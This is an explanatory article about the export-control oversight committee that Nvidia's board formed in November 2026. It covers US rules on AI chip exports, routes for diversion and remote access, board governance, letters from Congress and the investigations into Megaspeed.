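# Nvidia's National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee

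## Export controls, AI chips and what a board committee does

The National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee is a standing committee of the board of Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run many of the world's AI models. It oversees the company's national security policies, export control compliance and global trade risk. Nvidia announced the committee on 17 November 2026, five days after Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, resigned as chief executive over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. *Nvidia's board sets up an export control committee after Huang's exit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

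The affair was only part of the pressure on the board. CBS News linked the new committee to scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to some Southeast Asian companies and to concern that restricted products had reached China (*Nvidia's board forms export oversight panel after scrutiny over China chip sales*).

### Why Washington restricts the chips

Export controls are US rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries, users or uses without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, including Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. BIS introduced these controls in October 2022. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) restates the official reason, which is that the chips can support military intelligence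 and weapons of mass destruction.

Lawyers who advise the industry describe a wider purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls aim to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, including civilian ones. The two purposes are hard to separate because the same chips can train a shopping assistant one month and a model for an intelligence agency the next, and an outsider can't easily tell which. That helps explain why the rules depend more on how fast a chip is and who owns the buyer than on what the buyer promises to do with the chip.

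There is also a case for selling chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Roughly, the argument is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips remain its customers, while those who can't buy them will build on Chinese ones. Beijing also seems to accept that buying the chips creates dependence. It has restricted H200 imports to reduce China's reliance on American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

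### Who needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, on where it is going and on who owns the buyer.

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are on the control list.

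The tightest controls apply to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. That group includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The controls apply to the H200 even though a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures it. Under the foreign direct product rule, American controls cover goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, so a chip can fall under US law without ever having been in the United States.

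In November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country in the group. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS folded the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a scheme of licences for nearly the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it did. Quartz (2026) explained that the question arose from uncertainty over whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors there.

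Until mid-November 2026, Nvidia could sell advanced chips without a licence to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore that had no Chinese parent company, as long as Nvidia did not know that the order was for a forbidden user or use.

### How the rules stood for Nvidia's chips

When a sale needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a stated policy, such as a presumption of denial, where the applicant should expect a refusal, or case-by-case review, where officials weigh each application and may grant it. Until January 2026, BIS applied the presumption of denial to every application to send advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moved the H200 and comparable or slower chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total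 memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer and faster chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

The conditions say a good deal about what officials were worried about, and American supply comes up as often as security:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
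- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test a sample of each batch there and confirm that the chips perform as the application states.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that no barred party can use the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States before it can go to China, and it incurs a 25% tariff on entry.

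The Express Tribune reported that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. By then Beijing's limits were arguably tighter than Washington's. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, but gave no reason.

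The table sets out the position at the end of October 2026, with Malaysia standing in for several countries in the region.

| Transaction | Licence position |
|---|---|
| Nvidia ships H200s from the United States to a buyer in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| Nvidia ships faster chips to a buyer in China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Nvidia ships either to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
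| Nvidia ships either to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | No licence needed, unless Nvidia knows of a forbidden user or use |
| The Malaysian company sends the chips on to China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| The Malaysian company keeps the chips and rents their computing power to a user in China | In general, no licence needed |

### From Southeast Asia to China, by freight or by internet

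Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company lawfully buys a thousand of Nvidia's fastest chips and installs them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The chips can still end up serving a Chinese company in two ways, which the rules treated very differently.

One is diversion, the movement of controlled goods from the declared buyer or place to one that the rules forbid. The cloud company, or someone it sells to, might illegally ship the servers to Hong Kong. American controls cover the first export, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a single country, so the licence requirement still applies each time a chip is resold. Diversion is hard to detect. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion* summarises BIS's guidance of May 2025, which covers shipment through intermediate ports, misuse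 of data centres and disguised end users (those who finally use the goods, rather than the resellers or cloud companies that buy them).

The other way involves no shipment. The chips stay near Kuala Lumpur, and engineers in China log in, upload their data, train a model and download the result. For most of the period since 2022 this was lawful. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A chip that stays where it is has not been exported, and someone who only uses its computing power has received no controlled item. Neither opinion was written with today's AI in mind, but together they let Chinese companies rent the use of chips they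 could not buy. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) described Chinese companies training models in data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand.

BIS partly addressed this gap in May 2025, when it warned that supplying chips to data-centre companies may require a licence if the chips are used to train AI models "for or on behalf of" parties headquartered in China, the law firm Hughes Hubbard reported. But BIS based the warning on its powers over weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and it is doubtful how far it covered ordinary commercial models. An approved buyer in China had to screen the remote users of its H200s, but a Malaysian cloud company that bought faster chips without a licence had no licence conditions to meet.

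The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against remote use on 16 November 2026, the day before Nvidia announced its committee. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes remote-use arrangements as a way to circumvent the existing restrictions. Whether all the earlier arrangements were lawful is now in dispute, because BIS made assertions about them in the rule that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

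### Who is liable when a reseller passes chips on

Whoever moves a chip without the necessary licence breaks the law, so in a simple case of diversion the reseller is the first to offend. Whether the original seller is also liable depends largely on what it knew. American export law defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and a court or regulator can infer knowledge from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The law firm Reed Smith therefore told clients to check more carefully, follow up BIS's "red flags" and avoid "self-blinding".

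BIS recommends that a seller find out when the buyer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its data centre could run the equipment. A company that is four months old, has unnamed shareholders and has leased a building with too little electricity for its order should fail all three checks. If the seller ships anyway and the equipment is diverted, it will struggle to argue that it did not expect the diversion.

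Penalties are civil or criminal. BIS can fine a company for its own unlicensed export without proving that anyone there knew it was wrong, whereas a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and can bring an individual up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also put foreign companies on the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to provide them with controlled goods. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg pointed out that BIS can list a foreign company that trains certain AI models for Chinese parties even if no export violation has occurred.

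A seller that made honest checks and found nothing is in a much better position than one whose sales staff had doubts and kept quiet. In a large company, a regional account manager may be the first to have doubts, while the person who can stop the sale may be several levels higher, so it matters who reports to whom.

### What a board decides and what it supervises

Shareholders of an American company elect its board of directors. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where the law places a company's business under the direction of its board. In practice, the directors themselves hire and dismiss the chief executive, set top executives' pay, approve major acquisitions and share issues, and agree the broad strategy. Management decides nearly everything else, including which orders to accept, how to screen a buyer in Singapore and when to apply for a licence.

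The board supervises that second, much larger group of decisions. Directors ask whether the company has a working system for checking buyers, read reports on it, question the people who run it and replace them if necessary. Delaware courts treat a good-faith effort to do this as a legal duty, called the duty of oversight. Supervision is weaker because most directors have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year and get much of their information about the company through the executives they are supposed to supervise. Boards therefore rely on independent directors, who are not employees and have no material tie to the company beyond the board seat.

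Boards divide their work among committees of a few directors each. Permanent ones are called standing committees. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, requires listed companies to have standing committees for audit and executive pay but not for export controls, so Nvidia's board could design the oversight committee largely as it liked. Boards also form temporary committees for a single task, often an investigation. Nvidia's investigating committee is a temporary group of independent directors examining whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang. The oversight committee has the continuing job of supervising how the company controls its exports, whatever the investigators find.

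A committee's charter states its duties, powers and membership rules. The powers deserve the closest reading because two committees with the same name can have very different ones. Delaware law lets a board give a committee most of the board's authority, with a few exceptions such as changing the company's bylaws, but a board may also set up a committee that can only review and recommend. One committee might be able to order management to stop selling to a customer, while another could only advise the full board to do so.

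NVIDIA says the oversight committee will meet at least quarterly, both with management and in executive session, meaning without management present. In executive session, directors can discuss the chief executive's conduct, or whether they believed a presentation they have just heard. On a quarterly schedule, they can examine how the company checks its buyers, but they will not see most orders before the chips ship.

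### Dates in 2026

- **8 November:** Nvidia announces the investigating committee.
- **12 November:** Huang resigns as chief executive.
- **16 November:** BIS issues its rule on remote use of AI chips.
- **17 November:** Nvidia announces the oversight committee.
- **23 November:** The board reinstates Huang.
- **1 to 3 December:** Hearings take up the charge that Nvidia acted too late.

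## The committee announced on 17 November 2026

Nvidia announced the oversight committee in a four-paragraph press release, one paragraph of which is a quotation from the board's chair. The company has disclosed little else about the committee, so the wording of the release matters. Nvidia listed the committee's subjects and members, how often it will meet and which employees will report to it, but did not specify what the committee may decide.

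### Three subjects

Export control compliance is the clearest of the committee's three subjects. It covers checking buyers, applying for licences, following up on red flags and, since 16 November, complying with the BIS rule on remote use.

Nvidia did not define its "national security policies". They could include how it protects its designs from foreign intelligence services, who has access to them, and how it deals with American agencies. That would fit the suspicions about Huang's affair, which concern espionage as well as exports.

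Global trade risk is more commercial. A company can lose a great deal of money to trade rules without breaking any, because Washington can restrict a chip that Nvidia has already built and Beijing can discourage Chinese companies from buying it. New American controls in early 2025 on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, even changed executives' pay targets. According to NVIDIA's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before its annual meeting, the controls automatically lowered the revenue goal for the top cash bonus from $190 billion to $160 billion. (Revenue came to $215.9 billion, so executives would have met the original goal anyway.)

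The same three directors therefore oversee both Nvidia's compliance with the rules and how much the rules cost the company. These responsibilities can conflict in Southeast Asia, where directors may want fewer doubtful sales for the sake of compliance but more sales overall to replace revenue lost in China. Nvidia has not indicated which should take priority.

NVIDIA shortened the committee's name to the National Security and Export Control Committee in its 23 November release on Huang's reinstatement. The omission of "Oversight" is probably insignificant.

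### Which directors covered exports before

Until November 2026, Nvidia's board had three standing committees: one for audit, one for pay, and a Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. The governance committee oversaw export controls. Its duties included reviewing the company's policies on "trade compliance, regulatory matters, and related risks".

The governance committee also looked for new directors, approved transactions with insiders, reviewed lobbying and sustainability, and monitored the system for anonymous tips. It met three times in the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026. Nvidia highlighted six agenda topics from those meetings, including trade compliance and regulatory matters as one topic and shareholder proposals among the others. In the last three months of that fiscal year, the Justice Department announced two sets of criminal cases over the alleged smuggling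 of Nvidia chips to China.

Other directors also had some responsibility for the subject. The Audit Committee oversaw an annual review of the company's largest risks, and the full board, which met five times that year, remained responsible for major legal and regulatory risks. Nvidia had no chief compliance officer. Senior executives managed the risks in their own areas and reported on them to the directors.

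After the directors' self-assessments for fiscal 2026, Nvidia's board decided to focus on geopolitical and regulatory risks and on government affairs. These were among nine priorities, which also included growth planning and management development.

Against that background, four meetings a year on three related subjects is a real increase in attention. The committee also gives outsiders a specific group of directors to hold responsible.

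### The three directors

Suzanne Nora Johnson, the chair, has a law degree from Harvard and spent 21 years at Goldman Sachs, retiring as its vice chairman. She chairs the audit committee at the drug company Pfizer and sits on its regulatory and compliance committee, according to NVIDIA (2026), and until recently she chaired the board of the software company Intuit. She therefore has substantial experience of supervising a heavily regulated business. She joined Nvidia's board on 13 July 2026, about four months before she took on the committee.

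Stephen C. Neal, 77, joined the board in 2019. He is a trial lawyer who ran the law firm Cooley from 2001 to 2008 and chaired the clothing company Levi Strauss from 2011 to 2021. He has advised many boards on governance and has helped clients manage internal and government investigations. He was Nvidia's lead independent director, the person who runs the independent directors' private meetings and is their main link to the chief executive. He also chaired the governance committee.

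John O. Dabiri, a professor of aeronautics and mechanical engineering at the California Institute of Technology, joined Nvidia's board in 2020. His research is mostly on fluid mechanics. He has more experience advising government than the other two. From 2021 to January 2025, he served on President Biden's council of science advisers and on an advisory board to the energy secretary. He also sits on Nvidia's pay committee and joined its governance committee after the annual meeting in June 2025.

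Nvidia's biographies of the three in the proxy statement include no work in export law, intelligence or defence. The company's table of directors' skills has no column for those subjects. The nearest category is "Regulatory, Legal & Risk Management", which the board credited to Neal but not to Dabiri. The table omits Nora Johnson, who had not yet joined. Neal and Nora Johnson know how to question executives and run an inquiry, and Dabiri can follow a technical argument about what a chip can do. None of them is likely to spot by instinct that a licence application has used the wrong classification, so they will depend on Nvidia's staff and the outside experts for that.

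### How independent they are

NVIDIA describes all three as independent. For Neal and Dabiri, the board had already made that finding in May, under Nasdaq's rules.

Neal is still chairman emeritus and senior counsel at Cooley, which has represented Nvidia in court, including in a long shareholder lawsuit over the company's sales to cryptocurrency miners. Under Nasdaq rules, a director is not independent if he is a partner or executive officer of a firm that received more than 5% of its revenue or $200,000, whichever is larger, from the company in any of the past three years. Cooley is large enough that 5% of its revenue would be a lot of legal work, and a senior counsel may be neither a partner nor an executive officer. The board must still decide whether any other relationship would interfere with a director's judgment. Neal's tie to Cooley would matter most if the committee hired the firm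 as its counsel. Nvidia did not name the committee's counsel in its November releases.

The other two, Dabiri and Nora Johnson, have weaker ties. Dabiri sits on the pay committee, where only Aarti Shah had dealings with Nvidia that the company needed to disclose. Johnson and Mark Stevens, another Nvidia director, are both trustees of the University of Southern California, but that does not make either of them dependent on management.

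Nvidia's directors also own its shares. In the programme that began in mid-2025, about three-quarters of a director's target pay of $340,000 a year came in stock. Directors receive no extra fee for sitting on a committee. Within five years of joining, they must hold shares worth six times their annual cash fee, or $510,000 at the current rate. Losing a market therefore costs them a little money, as would a large penalty.

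The members' past responsibility for trade compliance is probably a bigger problem than money, and Nasdaq's test does not cover it. Neal chaired the committee that oversaw trade compliance, and Dabiri sat on it. If the new committee finds that Nvidia's checks were poor in 2025, Neal and Dabiri will have to ask what they missed. Their knowledge of the old arrangements could still be useful, and Dabiri had been on the governance committee for little more than a year. But Nora Johnson is the only one of the three members with no earlier decisions on the subject to defend, which is a good argument for having her as chair.

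### Reporting to the committee and to the chief executive

Nvidia already had a National Security Team and a Global Trade Compliance Team. Under the announcement, both report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive "on day-to-day operations". Colette Kress was interim chief executive on 17 November, and Huang has held the post since 23 November.

Suppose a compliance manager wants to hold an order from a cloud company in Singapore because nobody will name the buyer's owners. The sales team objects because the order is worth $300 million and the quarter ends in ten days. The chief executive can settle this as a day-to-day matter. If the chief executive decides to ship, the head of trade compliance can take the disagreement to Nora Johnson without the chief executive's permission, or raise it at the committee's next session without other executives. The chief executive knows this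 and may therefore decide differently.

Executive pay is one reason to want such a route. In fiscal 2026, the cash bonuses of Nvidia's top executives depended on revenue, and their performance shares depended on operating profit and shareholder return. All of these awards paid out at the maximum. Executives who earn more when the company sells more have a conflict of interest if they alone decide whether to refuse a sale.

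Companies often use the same arrangement for internal auditors, who need the chief executive's cooperation but may have to report on the chief executive. Nvidia's board had some experience with this, because its Audit Committee already met privately with the heads of what the company calls "key control functions".

How well this works depends on who appoints the heads of the two teams, sets their pay and can dismiss them, which Nvidia has not disclosed. If the chief executive does all three, an employee would need some courage to use the direct line. The directors might also hear about the Singapore order only after it had shipped, unless the team contacted them between their quarterly meetings.

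In its 23 November release, Nvidia said it is looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will "oversee compliance across NVIDIA" and report to the governance committee. Export controls are presumably part of compliance, so the trade team may have to work with an officer who reports to a different board committee than it does. Nvidia has not explained how the two reporting lines fit together. If Neal and Dabiri are still on both committees, they can pass information between the two, but it would be better for Nvidia to write down who decides.

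### Powers that depend on the charter

A board committee's charter would normally settle such questions. Nvidia publishes the charters of its audit, pay and governance committees, and its *Corporate Governance* page describes committee charters as part of its governance framework. The company does not appear to have published one for the oversight committee, and neither November release gives its terms. The table compares what Nvidia has disclosed with what only the charter or a board resolution could settle.

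| Question | What Nvidia has disclosed | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Can the committee hire its own advisers? | Yes; it is engaging national security counsel | Whether it needs the board's consent, and how much it may spend |
| Can it stop a sale? | Its role is "oversight" | Whether it can give management an order or must ask the full board |
| Does it control the two teams? | They report to it directly | Who appoints, pays and dismisses their heads |
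| Must its members be independent? | All three are | Whether the charter requires this of future members |
| Has it taken over exports from the governance committee? | It has board-level responsibility for them | Whether the governance committee keeps a share |
| Does it report to anyone outside Nvidia? | The board wants more engagement with government | Whether BIS, Congress or shareholders will see any findings |

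The committee can probably hire its own advisers. Nvidia's governance policies let each "principal committee" of the board hire outside advisers at the company's expense, without consent from management or the board. Nvidia had only three committees when it described that policy in May, so it isn't certain that the oversight committee counts as a principal one, but it would be strange for Nvidia to promise the committee independent experts and then make it ask permission to hire them.

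NVIDIA added that the committee's lawyers, rather than the committee, will retain the national security advisers. Companies often do this to improve the chance that legal privilege will cover the advisers' work. If privilege applies, the advisers can be franker with the directors, and shareholders who sue will find it harder to obtain the advisers' written work. The public may therefore learn little about what the advisers find.

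The committee's power to stop a sale is more doubtful. Nvidia described its role only in terms of supervision, saying it will "oversee", meet and "work closely" with experts. If the board had given the committee's three directors a veto over shipments, it would probably have said so, because the company's critics in Washington would have welcomed one. The committee can probably only question, investigate and recommend.

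That would still leave the committee with some influence. The full board can instruct the chief executive to drop a customer, and the committee's members vote on the board. With Huang back, the board should have eleven members again, so the committee's three members would need at least three colleagues to form a majority. Executives also seldom ignore a written recommendation from independent directors, because doing so would look terrible in a later investigation. But a recommendation takes time, and the order may ship before the board meets.

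### Letters from Congress

At least two members of Congress had written to Nvidia directors by name before the board created the committee.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote on 1 June 2026 to Brooke Seawell, chair of Nvidia's Audit Committee, and Tim Teter, its general counsel. She questioned whether the board was "exercising meaningful oversight" of export compliance (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited criminal cases that alleged the diversion of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers and chips, and contrasted them with Huang's public statements that there was no evidence of diversion.

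Warren asked for answers to four questions by 18 June:

1. Did the Audit Committee agree that diversion was a material legal or regulatory risk to Nvidia?
2. Had it reviewed the company's export compliance, customer checks and monitoring of products after sale since March, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling?
3. Had it commissioned any independent evaluation of the compliance programme?
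4. What records had it received in support of the claim that there was no evidence of diversion?

Warren described the matter as "squarely within the Audit Committee's authority", but under Nvidia's own division of work it belonged mainly to the governance committee. She had a reasonable argument for writing to Seawell, because she was also asking whether Nvidia had misled investors, and the Audit Committee oversees what the company reports to them. Still, if a senator's staff could read the filings and address the letter to a different committee, outsiders could not easily tell which committee was responsible. The oversight committee solves that problem, and its outside experts could carry out the kind of evaluation Warren raised in her third question, if the directors ask them to.

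John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Neal hours before Huang resigned. The Select Committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the letter. Moolenaar welcomed the board's decision to form its investigating committee but objected that the directors had announced a conclusion along with it, namely that they had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had suffered. He also cited a 10 November lawsuit in which shareholders accused Nvidia of misleading them about Huang's relationship. In these extracts he asked for an open-minded investigation but did not ask for a new standing committee.

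Other letters that month went to Huang, to Teter or to the government rather than to the directors:

- On 5 November Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, asked Huang to a closed-door briefing. They raised the company's defences against foreign espionage, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026).
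- On 11 November Warren and Chris Coons, another Democratic senator, asked the White House and the Commerce and State Departments to preserve their records on Nvidia's chip exports. The letter, also on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), set a deadline of 17 November for confirmation.
- On 12 November the three House chairmen tried Huang again and added requests to Teter and to Kessler at BIS. They also urged Congress to put four bills on chips and AI into the annual defence bill, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

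Moolenaar came closer to asking for something like the oversight committee in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). He said Nvidia "must now change its corporate practices" and choose leaders who put national security first. The board announced the oversight committee five days later. The same morning, the chairmen disclosed that Huang and Teter had agreed to transcribed interviews (Select Committee on the CCP, *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026).

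### The reason the board gave

Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair when Huang resigned. He explained the committee in the announcement by saying that advanced chips and "the emergence of artificial and superintelligence" present unprecedented challenges for national security, and that Nvidia has "both a responsibility and an opportunity" to lead the industry in meeting them.

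Jones did not mention Huang, Megaspeed, diverted chips or Congress; that context came from news reports. Stanciuc wrote that Washington had been pressing the board for answers about chips reaching China, and Betz (2026), in *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance*, cited the leadership crisis and tighter American restrictions.

Jones's reason may well be sincere, but it doesn't explain the timing. Washington had restricted sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China since 2022, and the board had gone four years without a separate committee. Nvidia gave a more helpful explanation in the last paragraph of the announcement, where it tied the decision to the board's "further commitment to enhance its engagement with relevant government stakeholders", meaning that the directors wanted a better relationship with Washington.

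The directors may have been moving slowly towards such a committee before November. By May they had listed geopolitical and regulatory risk among their priorities, and that month they appointed Nora Johnson, citing her knowledge of regulation. But it is hard to explain why they acted so quickly in November without the scandal and the pressure from Congress, where the House chairmen were pushing for new export control laws by the end of the year. A company that hopes to limit such laws has an interest in showing that its directors already oversee export compliance.

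## Megaspeed and the suspicion of espionage

Huang's resignation and much of the pressure from Congress go back to one customer, Megaspeed International of Singapore. News coverage has often merged three claims about it: that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, that Chinese intelligence targeted Jensen Huang through a Megaspeed executive, and that she received Nvidia's secrets or favours from Huang. Each could be true without the others, since a company can divert chips without employing a spy, for example.

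### A cloud company with a Chinese past

Megaspeed is headquartered in a glass tower in Singapore's Marina Bay district. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, presents it as the sort of young technology company Singapore likes to attract. The company began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

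AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) cites Singapore corporate records in which Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, which implies a starting point of about $33 million. Revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to just over $294 million in 2024. Revenue of a tenth of assets is low, but normal for a cloud company that bought most of its equipment during the year and had only begun to rent it out. It would also fit a company that was buying for somebody else, so the accounts do little to show which Megaspeed was.

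Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips over several years, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026), which cites the Guardian. A reliable count of the chips may have to come from Megaspeed. On 12 November 2026, the company said it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of the chips. A cloud company should already know how many chips it has and where they are, though Megaspeed may simply want an outsider to vouch for the total.

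Megaspeed may have bought Nvidia's chips indirectly. Nvidia sells many of its data-centre chips to server makers, which build them into machines and sell those on. American investigators asked Nvidia about both its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The Singapore police wanted information about one American server supplier in particular, Supermicro. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the fullest official account of the police inquiry, companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had stayed there.

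Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, was Megaspeed's chief executive and chair when the investigations began. The ministry called her "one of the key controllers". She is not related to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed said she left on 30 August 2025 and no longer has a role there (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan, is now chairman and chief executive.

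American investigators have also been asking who owns Megaspeed, which could matter as much as where its chips are. The licence requirement depends on a buyer's ultimate parent, so unlicensed deliveries to Malaysia broke the rules if Megaspeed's parent was still Chinese, even if no server has been moved since. In the November 2026 rule that blacklisted Megaspeed, BIS listed "7Road International" as an alias of both its Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). That is a reason to ask about the connection, but an alias can be an old name and is weak evidence of who holds the shares.

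### Investigations in Washington and Singapore

Two governments have investigated Megaspeed, for different possible offences.

| Investigator | Began | Subject | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | 2024 | Breaches of export controls | Inquiry paused at the Justice Department's request |
| US Justice Department | After June 2025 | Crimes by Megaspeed | Open |
| Singapore police and customs | February 2025 | False declarations about server purchases | Open against Megaspeed and six people; insufficient evidence against Alice Huang |

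The US Department of Justice (2026) gave the American account in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing "suspicious activity" while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents interviewed Alice Huang and carried out an end-use check, an inspection of whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as declared. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

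No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The joint statement six days later also announced no charges, and referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its police can act only if somebody broke Singapore law, for example by lying in Singapore about where a server was going. The ministry says the police began investigating on their own initiative and learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS visit. They interviewed Alice Huang the same day and took her passport.

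The US government calls that visit an "enforcement action" that it carried out with Singaporean officers, while Singapore calls it a "voluntary" check by BIS. The difference matters a little, because a company that agrees to an inspection usually has more control over what the inspectors see.

To prove that a declaration was false, the Singapore police had to find out where the servers ended up, but the records they needed were abroad. They complain that Supermicro gave them limited cooperation. They raised this with American officials on 7 July 2025 and, from September, several more times with the Justice Department and the FBI, with little result.

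In February 2026 the authorities concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that they cited the limited information they had received. The finding therefore does little to clear her, and it covers only her. The case against Megaspeed and six other people continues, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

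The police concluded that Alice Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. On 26 February they handed back her passport, and she left the same day. The ministry mentions no American request to keep her there.

### Whether chips reached China

Megaspeed denied the allegations in a statement after Bloomberg questioned its operations in December 2025. It threatened legal action and said there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company also said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had taken part in inspections and reviews over six months that had confirmed its innocence.

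The American account is hard to reconcile with that. The joint statement describes the BIS inspection as a step towards a criminal investigation and does not mention a clearance.

Nvidia defended its customer in even stronger terms, saying that the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Yet Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed that year, 2025. The suspension may have been only a precaution, taken because the government had asked for Nvidia's sales records. But if Nvidia later concluded that Megaspeed was honest, it should be able to say whether it resumed sales and what evidence persuaded it.

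How much an inspection can prove depends on what the inspectors check. Suppose a company has bought 5,000 servers for a data centre in Malaysia. If inspectors match all 5,000 serial numbers there with the sales records, they have good evidence that nobody had shipped any of the servers elsewhere by that day. If they check only 200, they have to assume the other 4,800 are there too. If they visit the head office in Singapore instead, they can examine paperwork and question the chief executive, but they won't see the servers. Even a perfect match in Malaysia would not show who owns the company or who is using the chips over the internet.

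When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were taking part in diversion or would do so. Bot Mutiny points out that the rule does not say a diversion occurred. BIS doesn't need to prove one, because the list is partly preventive and the legal test is reasonable cause to believe that a company poses such a risk. The listing shows that officials took the risk seriously enough to act, but a prosecutor would have to establish much more.

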